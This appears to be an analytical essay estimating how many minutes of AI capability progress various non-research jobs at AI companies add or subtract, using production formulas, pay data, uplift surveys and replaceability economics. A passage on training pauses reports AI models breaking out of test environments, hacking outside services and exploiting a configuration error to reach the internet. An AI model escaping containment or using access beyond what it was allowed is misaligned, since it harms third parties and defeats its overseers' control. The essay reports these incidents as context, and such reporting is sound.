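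Local opposition constrains data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and of $85 billion worth of projects cancelled over three years. The computing capacity isn't necessarily lost, since a developer may build elsewhere, but it is delayed, and somebody has to find another site.

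When chips or power are unavailable at any price, the elasticity of machines with respect to spending is zero, and the salesperson's $2 million has no effect on capabilities through this route. More often, the company gets some extra machines and otherwise pays more for the ones it would have had anyway. If 1% more spending gets it 0.3% more machines, the salesperson's 32 minutes become about ten. Long contracts also lower this elasticity. Anthropic plans to spend more than $200 billion on Google's and Amazon's cloud services, and a good month of sales doesn't change how many machines arrive under contracts it has already signed.

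The same shortage makes other jobs more valuable. If the company has cash it can't spend, another salesperson adds little, but a procurement manager who finds an unused block of chips adds that whole block to the company's computing capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so scarcity probably delays the effect of money more often than it prevents it.

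The effect of policy staff on capabilities is harder to estimate, because its size is uncertain and often so is its direction. Some argue for new power lines and faster permits, which bring computing power online sooner. Others help governments write rules that restrict AI companies. 80,000 Hours thinks AI companies were instrumental in bringing about the US government's executive order on AI safety.

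### Users and data

Product managers, designers and customer-support staff attract and keep users. Users pay, so part of this work affects capabilities through revenue. A support agent who prevents customers worth $10 million a year from leaving does as much to fund research computing as the salesperson who won them.

The other part of the effect comes through data. People's conversations with a chatbot, their corrections and their complaints show where the model fails, and the company can use some of this material to train the next one, if its contracts and the law allow it. Nobody can usefully estimate how much this data adds to the next model's capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, let alone of how much 1% more data improves a model. Using data's share of spending as the estimate would understate the effect of usage data,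 which comes free with the product.

The kind of data matters too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering the text used in the first stage of training gives a one-time boost. Data for the later stages, such as graded examples and practice tasks, may be easier to keep producing. A support team that documents a recurring failure well could supply useful examples for these stages. A million more ordinary conversations may add almost nothing, since the company already has plenty.

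80,000 Hours considers fine-tuning and building applications less likely than larger training runs to speed up the most advanced AI. But it points to an indirect path, in which better products attract investment that pays for faster progress later. Each step probably passes on much less than the full effect of the one before, so the overall effect is likely to be small and slow.

### How much the exponents matter

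The estimates above use Greenblatt's central exponents. The table shows how they change under his alternative exponents, and under the assumption that experiment computing is the only input and that doubling it doubles the pace. The salesperson's row covers only experiments, so it leaves out the step from larger training runs.

| Worker | Labour 0, computing 1 | Labour 0.3, computing 0.7 | Labour 0.55, computing 0.45 | Labour 0.7, computing 0.3 |
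|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support worker who saves 100 researchers 0.5% of their time | 0 minutes | 26 minutes | 48 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Recruiter who lands six researchers a month earlier | 0 minutes | 16 minutes | 29 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Salesperson who adds $2 million of research computing | 70 minutes | 49 minutes | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |

With the central exponents, the support worker comes out ahead, but if computing matters more than Greenblatt thinks, the salesperson does. Excluding the zeros, the estimates within each row vary about two- to threefold. The first link of each chain is more uncertain than that. For example, the recruiter's estimate changes twelvefold depending on whether they saved a month or a year.

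### When one weak link spoils the whole

The chain rule gives the effect of a small increase in an input. It is less useful for estimating what happens when a piece of work fails completely, which some non-research jobs exist mainly to prevent.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model for such cases in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although thousands of other parts had worked. In Kremer's model, production consists of many tasks, and each worker has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, the share of the product's value that survives their part of the work. Output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

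output ∝ *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

With 50 tasks done at 99% quality, output is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61% of its maximum. If one person's quality drops to 50%, output is roughly halved, however good the other 49 are. Two mediocre workers can't replace one good one, because adding workers doesn't make up for a badly done task. The loss is also larger when everyone else is better, because output was higher to begin with. Kremer used this to explain why firms with excellent staff in one role pay for excellent staff in the others.

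Contributions come out much larger in the model than in the chains above. Suppose the example company's payroll, network, contracts and so on were all O-ring tasks. A team that raised the quality of one of them from 98% to 99% would speed up the whole company by about 1%, or 89 hours a year. Split among 30 people, that is still about three hours each.

The O-ring model greatly overstates the effect of most office work. A late expense claim annoys a researcher but doesn't affect the training run, and a colleague usually catches a mistake in a contract. The model fits work where an error can go unnoticed and then affect everything, such as configuring the machines or keeping intruders out.

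A milder model may suit other functions better. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses it to relate computing to research labour. Its parameter ρ expresses the elasticity of substitution, with 0 for Cobb–Douglas and negative values for complements. If each input has half the weight and ρ is −0.4, unlimited labour on a fixed stock of machines could make software progress at most six times as fast. Across economists' estimates of ρ, this ceiling ranges from about two to about a hundred times.

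The same formula works for support staff. If their work has a weight of 5% in research and ρ stays at −0.4, doubling the amount of support would speed research up by about 3%, and unlimited support would speed it up by only 14%. Cutting support in half would slow research by 4%, but cutting it by 99% would slow it by 44%. So a lab can be unable to do without its finance department even if hiring one more accountant would add very little.

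### Work that slows progress

Some employees slow capabilities progress, at least in the short run. Security staff restrict what researchers can install and which machines they can reach. Safety reviewers test models before release and may ask for changes, and compliance staff make sure the company follows the law. The same calculation gives the delay they cause. A security rule that takes two hours a year from each of the example company's 2,000 researchers sets progress back by 3.2 hours, which cancels out the contribution of four of the support workers above.

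Cunningham and colleagues expect that even minor obstacles to releasing models will slow revenue growth, and with it growth in computing power. If a review delays a profitable model by a month, the company loses a month of the extra sales that model would have brought in.

It isn't always obvious from a job title whether the work speeds up or slows down AI capabilities. 80,000 Hours thinks some roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risks could even slow AI progress, but also gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example in the other direction. This technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers use it to make models behave as intended, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field.

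Decisions to stop training can outweigh all of this. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. In August, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but continued smaller training runs, other research and product work. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, whose agents had also caused incidents, had paused some training too.

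OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, then fixed the flaws they found. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

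If a two-week pause stopped all progress at the example company, the company would lose 336 hours of progress, as much as the support worker contributes in about 420 years. That figure is too high for OpenAI, because its August pause was only partial, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much progress it lost. If a partial pause reduced the example company's progress by a tenth while it lasted, the loss would be 34 hours, or about 42 years of the support worker's contributions. The company may recover some of that loss later, because researchers can prepare experiments during the pause and run them when the machines are free.

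The September pause probably slowed progress more per day. OpenAI wrote that on 1 October it resumed "internal inference of our frontier models" as well as training, so staff had gone 11 days without the company's best AI systems for their own work. Agents do a growing share of research, so the pause took away labour as well as training time.

An ordinary safety reviewer can at most make a pause more likely, so she shouldn't get credit for all of it. Executives decided on OpenAI's pauses after public incidents, and Fortune reports that some in the industry attributed the August pauses directly to a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed. If a reviewer's evidence raises the chance of a pause like August's by one percentage point, the expected delay to the example company is 1% of 34 hours, or about 20 minutes.

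Her chances depend on the company's rules, which can change. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios wrote that OpenAI's August decision to slow work on Astra, its newest model, might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns.

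Security work can also prevent a stoppage. The September pause began with a configuration error, a weak link of the kind Kremer described. Suppose OpenAI lost a third of the progress it would have made in those 11 days. An equivalent loss at the example company would be 88 hours. An engineer who had found the error before the model did would have brought progress forward by as much as the support worker does in 110 years. However, the engineer's rules about passwords and access might slow researchers down during the rest of the year.

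## What pay, surveys and output counts show

The estimates so far come from formulas and from guesses about what a worker achieves in a year. AI companies also know how much they pay their staff, how productive staff think they are, and how much code staff produce. This information doesn't measure how much sooner a worker makes AI capabilities arrive, but it can show whether the estimates are plausible.

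### Why a salary is evidence

In a competitive labour market, a firm keeps hiring for as long as the next person brings in more money than they cost. The money they bring in is their marginal revenue product, the extra output multiplied by what the firm earns on it. This usually falls as the firm hires more people for the same job, so the firm stops hiring when it equals pay. If an AI company employs 100 recruiters who each cost it $500,000 a year, including shares and benefits, the 100th should be worth about $500,000 a year to it. That is the value of having 100 recruiters instead of 99, so pay is evidence about a worker's gross contribution, not their net contribution.

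A firm that has to raise pay to attract more people will stop hiring sooner. Suppose the company must offer 0.25% more to get 1% more recruiters, and has to give its existing recruiters the same raise. The 101st then costs $500,000 plus an extra $1,250 for each of the other 100, or $625,000 in all, and the company hires only if the newcomer is worth at least that much. In general,

marginal revenue product = pay × (1 + 1/ε)

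where ε is the percentage increase in people willing to work there when pay rises by 1%. Here it is 4. Economists call this kind of employer power monopsony. AI companies compete hard for staff, which limits it, but few employers can offer a researcher tens of thousands of the newest chips.

Star researchers don't fit this model, because nobody else does quite the same job. Their pay depends on bargaining. The winning company has to match the next-highest bidder and won't pay more than it thinks the researcher is worth, so a huge offer suggests that at least two companies value that person highly. It doesn't show how much of that value comes from faster research and how much comes from prestige or from keeping the person away from a rival.

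### How spending divides between people and computing

Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That excludes restricted stock units, which are shares that staff mostly earn over four years, because Anthropic won't record their cost until it lists on the stock market. It expects to record another $23.7 billion for the units it has already granted, over an average of about 2.1 years. That is about $4.5 million for each of its 5,300 employees, or roughly $2 million a year. The average covers everyone from receptionists to research leads, so most people presumably get much less and a few get far more.

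Research spending is easier to compare across companies. Epoch AI broke down the costs of Anthropic and of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026. The last column below is calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| Company and period | Research computing | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
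| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At most 41% |

The staff figures include salespeople and administrators, so researchers' share is lower. The Anthropic row came from press reports and is already out of date. The revenue and operating loss in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* imply that the company's operating costs totaled $12.65 billion in 2025. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, computing took $7.3 billion of that. The remaining $5.35 billion, for staff and everything else, is nearly twice Epoch's figure.

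*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is about $12 billion a year, and the stock awards will add about $11 billion a year in costs. On that basis, Anthropic's people will cost almost as much as its research computing did. Many of them do no research, so the estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' pay makes up a third of the cost of training models, is about as good as any.

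OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its R&D computing budget on final training runs in 2024, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that this was not unusual. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If a company has spare money for research computing, most of it will therefore probably go to experiments, the route counted in the estimates for the example company.

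### A salary in minutes

Suppose the example company's 2,000 researchers cost $1 million each and its 3,000 other employees $500,000 each. Its wage bill is then $3.5 billion, or 26% of its combined spending on staff and research computing, close to the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai. Its research budget is $10 billion for computing plus $2 billion for researchers, so one non-research worker's cost equals 0.004% of that budget.

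The company could have spent that $500,000 on research computing instead. With Greenblatt's central exponents, an extra $1 million of research computing brings progress forward by about 16 minutes a year, so $500,000 would bring it forward by about eight. If the company employs someone purely to speed up research, and judges correctly, it must expect that person to bring progress forward by at least as much.

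The exchange rate can also be used in reverse, to find how much computing the company would have to buy to match the earlier estimates. The table shows the results, first with Greenblatt's central exponents and then with the pair that gives computing more weight, which he considers somewhat plausible.

| Worker | Cost to the company | Equivalent computing, labour 0.55 and computing 0.45 | Equivalent computing, labour 0.3 and computing 0.7 |
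|---|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | $1 million | $3.7 million | $1.3 million |
| Recruiter who lands six researchers a month earlier | $500,000 | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Support worker who saves 100 researchers 0.5% of their time | $500,000 | $3.1 million | $1.1 million |

With the central exponents, every worker in the table is worth several times their pay, so the company should move money from machines to hiring until the gap closes. It doesn't, perhaps because good researchers are hard to find. But for monopsony alone to explain a ratio of 3.7, the company would have to raise everybody's pay by 2.7% to get 1% more researchers. This is conceivable for the very best people but hard to believe for IT technicians, so the support worker's 48 minutes is probably far more than the next support worker would add.

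With the exponents in the last column, the researcher and the recruiter are worth only slightly more than they cost. This suggests a labour exponent below Greenblatt's 0.55, as did most of Forethought's interviews, but the pay evidence is weak because the salaries are invented. If researchers' pay were a third of the research budget, each would cost $2.5 million, and the central estimate would be only about 1.5 times their pay.

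The exchange rate changes quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If the example company tripled its research computing with the same staff, a researcher would still bring progress forward by 58 minutes, but matching that with machines would cost $11 million instead of $3.7 million. So as computing budgets grow, a company should be willing to pay researchers more, even if they get no better. At the example company's original computing budget, a star who costs $20 million a year has to bring progress forward by more than five hours, about as much as five or six average researchers, to be worth more than spending the money on computing.

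### Value to revenue and value to capabilities

Most non-research staff don't work purely to speed up research. Their pay is evidence of what they add to the company's income, and only what is left after paying them can buy machines. If a tax accountant who costs $500,000 saves the company $500,000, nothing is left for research. If the company has the market power described above and the accountant saves it $625,000, the surplus is $125,000. Spending a fifth of that on research computing brings progress forward by 24 seconds.

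The salesperson in the earlier example did much better, at 32 minutes, because $10 million of new sales paid for $2 million of computing. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. The sales would therefore leave the company $6.6 million, or $6.1 million after the salesperson's pay. A company that could gain that much from one more salesperson should hire hundreds more, until the surplus disappeared.

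Anthropic may have grown too fast to have hired as many salespeople as would be worthwhile. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and hiring takes time. But Anthropic also told investors that it has consistently had more demand from customers than computing to serve them. A new customer then mostly displaces another, and a salesperson adds only the difference between what the two would pay. So while computing is scarce, an extra salesperson more plausibly speeds up AI capabilities by a few minutes a year than by half an hour.

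Pay also can't show the direction of the effect. A compliance lawyer may earn as much as a recruiter and slow capabilities down.

### Asking staff how much they gain

Economists can also ask people what difference something makes to their work. Most recent surveys are about uplift, which is how much faster or more productive staff become with AI tools. These surveys are relevant here because the tools add to a company's labour, as extra staff do, and because a survey about the effect of a recruiter or an assistant would have the same problems.

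METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a survey in May 2026 of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them about speed, meaning how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and about value. One value question was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

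The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2. The gap probably reflects low-value tasks that people take on with AI, which Greenblatt also noticed. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that isn't important to the project. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI progress would be 55% faster if all the staff of an AI company worked three times as fast, but 14% faster if the gain were 1.4 times.

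Even the value answers are probably too high. METR recruited respondents mainly through GitHub (a website where programmers share code), academic directories, its own contacts and X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. In its earlier trial, 16 experienced developers overestimated AI's time savings by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had answered tenfold or more to at least two value questions. It could check the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

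The parallelisation penalty should have made the answers about copies higher than the answers about months. With an exponent of 0.6, it would take about 1.75 copies to replace somebody whose gain is 1.4. METR expected this gap but found no clear sign of it. Respondents may not have thought about coordination, so surveys like this one probably can't be used to estimate the penalty.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer, not the worker, gets most of the benefit. What researchers would give up to keep support staff is weak evidence for the same reason, since a researcher may value an assistant for making the working day more pleasant, while the company may value only the extra research.

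### The fourfold figure

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report released with the model) that its technical staff estimated their productivity uplift from the model at about 4x. According to METR, the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. In the Redwood Research post that also contains his formula, Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew what the question was, how long people had thought about their answers, or whether the company believed the result.

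He distinguishes four things that "uplift" could mean. Suppose everyone at a company spends 10 hours a week directing AI agents that write code ten times as fast as a person and 30 hours on everything else, and would find it just as good to work 1.5 times as fast at everything without AI. The four meanings then give widely different answers.

| Meaning | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
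| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to work without AI to be as useful as now? | 1.5 times |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many staff would the company need without AI? | About 2 times |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 3.25 times |
| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the code did AI write? | Perhaps 95% |

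The third answer adds 100 hours of coding by hand to the other 30 hours and divides the total by 40. The second uses the exponent of 0.6. Only serial labour acceleration can be used directly in Greenblatt's formula, and his own guess for it was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. An acceleration of 1.55 makes overall AI progress 18% faster, while a true fourfold acceleration would make it 75% faster. If he came to believe the acceleration was fourfold, he would expect AI that can take over coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

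Anthropic also wrote that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt thinks about fivefold would be enough, and that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would say eightfold. In Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic's claim implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. That is close to what most of Forethought's interviews suggested, and it would make a researcher-year at the example company worth about 26 minutes. But this estimate of the exponent holds only if Anthropic meant serial acceleration. If its staff were thinking of how long last week's work would have taken by hand, the claim is weak evidence about the exponent.

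The choice of uplift figure also affects estimates of whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that productivity rises 9% per point on the Epoch index by spreading the fourfold uplift over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, though they say fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Greenblatt's figure of 1.55 would give a gain of about 3% per point, much further below the 15% threshold.

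### Counting output

Counting what people produce avoids relying on their opinions, and by that measure the gains at AI companies are very large. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote 90% of the contributions in September. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Either code output rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the two counts measure different things.

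If code were a good measure of labour speed, a 45-fold rise would make overall progress 5.7 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about nine weeks. Greenblatt estimated that the speedup in April, when the eightfold rise had largely happened, was at most 1.2.

When one company told its developers to double their output, human reviewers didn't keep up with the extra code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) covers 802 developers there, whose pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally checks) rose to 2.09 times their earlier level per developer. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system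 reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The extra changes were not obviously worse. The number of changes per developer rose 1.8-fold, while the number that undid earlier changes rose 1.4-fold. But AI-written changes took 22% longer from start to finish than other changes by the same person in the same month, after adjusting for size. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 AI developers and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the changes by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few prolific users.

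Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also reports more new applications without a matching rise in total use. Releasing an application is very different from improving an AI model, so the 30% figure can't be applied to AI research. The study does show that most of a gain in coding activity can be lost before it reaches the finished product.

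One reason is that the steps that haven't sped up limit the overall pace. Suppose that 30% of the time it takes to improve a model goes into writing code, 40% into waiting for experiments and 30% into deciding what to do and checking the results. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the whole process takes 73% as long as before and runs only 1.37 times as fast. The company can do somewhat better by using extra code to save time on other steps, for example by making experiments smaller. It can also do worse if the extra code lengthens the queue for reviewers and machines.

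Output counts for non-research staff have the same weakness. A recruiter with an AI assistant might put forward twice as many candidates, and look twice as productive, while filling no more posts. If researchers spend 200 hours interviewing the extra candidates, the recruiter has set progress back by ten minutes. A salesperson gets credit for every contract they sign, including those with customers who would have bought anyway.

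### Trials inside companies

A company could settle many of these questions by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI developers to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, and compare their progress. They acknowledge that this is expensive and suggest a cheaper version in which teams get extra AI labour instead of extra people. Their survey of research managers about the value of extra staff and computing is cheaper still. METR also recommends surveying managers or in-house productivity researchers rather than individual staff, because they are closer to being experts on what spending on tools is worth.

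Trials would work well for large changes. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² teams, where σ is how much results normally vary between teams and δ is the effect to detect. If teams' yearly progress varies by 30%, and doubling a team's computing speeds it up by 37%, as Greenblatt's formula implies, 11 teams in each group would be enough. Detecting the 26% speedup from doubling a team's researchers would take about 21 in each group.

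A single support worker's effect is too small to measure this way. Detecting a 0.5% gain would need 57,600 teams in each group, and the example company has perhaps 200. The only practical way to study such jobs is to measure the effect on an early step, where it is large, and calculate the rest. For instance, a company could randomly assign some research vacancies to recruiters with a lighter workload. If vacancies normally take 90 days to fill, give or take 45, 36 vacancies in each group would be enough to show whether the extra attention saves a month, the assumption used to get the recruiter's 29 minutes.

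Managers' judgements could help with jobs that have no such countable result. METR suggests asking employers, as well as workers, what they would accept in return for losing AI tools. A research manager could similarly be asked to choose between keeping the team's assistant and having a larger computing budget. If she would give up at most $300,000 of computing to keep the assistant, the assistant is worth about five minutes a year at the example company.

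## Who would have done the job otherwise

All the minutes calculated so far are gross. AI companies seldom leave a job undone for long, so a net estimate has to account for the replacement, the person who would have held the job if this worker hadn't taken it.

The replaceability argument is the simplest way to estimate a worker's effect. If the worker turned the job down, the company would give it to the next candidate, who is nearly as good, since both reached the end of a competitive selection process. So the worker's choice changes very little, even if the job itself achieves a lot.

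MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. Her replacement would have saved nine, so she saves only one more life a week than if she hadn't taken the job. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* applies the same reasoning to work that does harm: if a person refuses a banking job, someone else will take it and probably give less to charity. A recruiter at an AI company could likewise argue that AI will arrive just as soon without them.

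If the replacement does nine tenths of the work, the recruiter's 29 minutes a year shrink to about three. MacAskill's nine tenths is not a measurement, and a page later he guesses instead that half of the benefit would have happened anyway, which would leave the recruiter with more than 14 minutes.

### One more willing worker

The argument assumes the number of jobs is fixed. If companies hire more people when more good candidates apply, a newcomer adds to the staff as well as displacing somebody.

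Suppose 10,000 recruiters work in a market where every employer pays the going rate, and one more person becomes willing to work at that rate. Pay then falls slightly, by a fraction *x*, until employers want exactly as many recruiters as there are people who want the work. Two elasticities determine what happens. The demand elasticity, E_d, is the percentage by which employers add jobs when pay falls by 1%. The supply elasticity, E_s, is the percentage of workers who leave when pay falls by 1%. The new jobs have to equal the newcomer minus the people who leave:

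10,000 × E_d × x = 1 − 10,000 × E_s × x

Solving for *x* and putting it back into the left-hand side gives

extra jobs = E_d ÷ (E_d + E_s)

The size of the market doesn't affect how many jobs a newcomer adds or how many workers they displace. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, the newcomer adds two thirds of a job and displaces a third of a worker. Pay falls by 0.0067%, or about $33 on a $500,000 salary.

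The formula gives an average, which is how 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* answers the objection that no company revises its hiring plan over $33. Most newcomers change nothing, but a few lead an employer to create a job. If a newcomer lowers wages from $15.01 to $15.00 an hour, and there is an even chance this leads to one more hire, the expected effect is half a job.

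The elasticities for AI companies are unknown, and studies of other employers don't narrow them down much. The post cites a supply elasticity of 1.4 for teachers at a Norwegian school, and estimates from 0.1 to 3.8 for nurses at a single hospital. With a demand elasticity of 1, those figures would mean that one worker's decision to take or leave a job changes total employment by between a fifth and nine tenths of a job.

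The kind of work is a better guide. Recruiters, accountants and most lawyers have skills that transfer easily, so they leave for other industries when pay falls. Their supply is therefore elastic, and a newcomer adds less than half a job. If the company's supply elasticity for recruiters is 4, as in the earlier market power example, one more willing recruiter adds a fifth of a recruiter, or about six minutes a year instead of 29.

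By contrast, the supply of researchers who have trained for years and want to do nothing else is inelastic, so each newcomer has a bigger effect. But employers also find such people hard to do without, so demand is inelastic too, which reduces the effect. With a demand elasticity of 0.3 and a supply elasticity of 0.1, a newcomer adds three quarters of a job on net.

### Budgets, hiring bars and empty posts

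The formula assumes that pay moves until supply meets demand. At an AI company it may not.

If managers have approved 40 posts for recruiters, a 41st willing recruiter doesn't add a job. Medical schools with a fixed number of places work the same way. So does an employer who pays more than it needs to, because extra applicants only lengthen the queue. A consultant quoted in Kommersant's *Anthropic пишет алгоритм успеха* put pay at the biggest AI companies at 2 to 2.5 times the usual level, and the article cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates spend thousands of dollars preparing for Anthropic's interviews. Ordinary office jobs probably have a queue like this, in which case the formula's answer is too high.

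Budgets can change quickly, though. According to MokaHR, a human-resources software company, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff in January 2026 that the company planned to "dramatically slow our rate of growth". Two months later, OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff by the end of the year. A company with a target that high may not find enough suitable people, in which case each one it hires adds to its staff instead of taking a job someone else would have filled.

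Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* generalises from that case. He argues that many firms have no quota and hire everyone who meets their standard, as he says the trading firm Jane Street does, so taking a job there doesn't stop anyone else from getting one. In the formula, demand elasticity is then infinite, and the newcomer adds one whole job. Kuhn concedes that hiring this way may be irrational, but thinks it's what firms do.

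Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had set out the supply-and-demand view in January 2013, replied under Kuhn's post that firms set their own hiring bar, and will raise it as their field gets crowded and lower it as people leave. Suppose an AI company hires everyone who scores above 80 in its interviews, and 100 extra people pass. Managers run short of time to train them and raise the bar, which excludes 40 people who would otherwise have been hired. The 100 extra people have then added 60 jobs, or 0.6 each, even though every recruiter at the company would truthfully say that nobody was turned away for lack of a post.

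Christiano's reply seems right over several years. It is weaker over a few months, because the hiring bar may lag well behind changes in the supply of candidates, particularly at a company growing as fast as OpenAI did when, by MokaHR's figures, it went from 770 to 3,531 employees in ten months. Kuhn also objects that hiring is too opaque to analyse, but Christiano's argument is stronger here too, because opacity is no reason to assume that one more applicant means one more worker.

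Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on the same post, estimated the usual effect at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job. For the recruiter, that would be 6 to 23 minutes.

Some posts stay empty when the first choice says no, and nearly all stay empty for a while. For a single vacancy, the share of a worker's gross contribution that survives as net is

net share = 1 − p × q × (1 − d/T)

where *p* is the chance that the company would have filled the post with somebody else, *q* is the replacement's output as a fraction of the worker's, *d* is the extra time needed to find the replacement, and *T* is how long the worker stays. Take a 95% chance of filling the post, a replacement who is 90% as good, a two-month delay and a three-year stay. The net share is 19%, which turns 29 minutes a year into 5.6. If the company were certain to fill the post at once, the share would be 10%. So the empty months and the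 small risk of never finding anyone matter about as much as the difference in quality.

This formula shouldn't be multiplied by the employment formula, because it holds the number of posts fixed and follows one vacancy, while the employment formula lets the number of posts change.

### How good the next candidate is

Employers often say that losing their first choice would be a serious setback, while applicants tend to assume that the runner-up is about as good. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) examines when each is right, using a spreadsheet to draw random pools of applicants and compare the best with the second best.

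If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up shrinks as more people apply and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If a standard deviation among recruiters is 20% of an average recruiter's output, the gap is 6% of that average. The best of 300 applicants is far above average, so the runner-up does about 96% as much as the best applicant.

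If ability is lognormally distributed, meaning its logarithm is normal and a few people are far better than the rest, the gap between the best applicant and the next best grows with the number of applicants. More competition makes the top candidate harder to replace, because a larger pool is more likely to contain somebody exceptional.

That result is about the absolute gap, but estimating *q* requires the gap as a share of the winner's output, which doesn't grow. With 300 applicants, that share depends mostly on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. When σ is 0.2, someone one standard deviation above the median does 22% more than the median applicant, and the runner-up typically does about 94% of the winner's work. Even when σ is 1, and the same person does 2.7 times as much as the median applicant, the runner-up typically does about three quarters of the winner's work, so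 most of it would have happened anyway.

80,000 Hours is unsure which distribution fits real jobs. It mentions evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine, but suspects a long tail in academic research. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* notes that a lognormal distribution with a small spread is practically the same as a normal one. For office jobs, the 95% figure looks reasonable only if the spread is modest, and nobody has published figures for AI companies.

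The real gap is smaller for two reasons. First, interviews measure ability badly, and if scores correlate only 0.5 with later performance, the expected gap between the top two applicants shrinks by half. Second, companies often hire in batches; OpenAI's plan for 2026 implied about 12 hires a day. If a company hires ten people, the relevant gap is between the tenth and eleventh best applicants, which under the lognormal distribution is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second.

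Screening for values, by contrast, can widen the gap between the best two candidates. Every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. If only 20 of 100 qualified applicants got through, the expected gap between the best two would rise only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.46 standard deviations. Such screening can also lead a company to pass over the most skilled applicant. The replacement might then have been better at the work than the person hired, whose net contribution would be negative.

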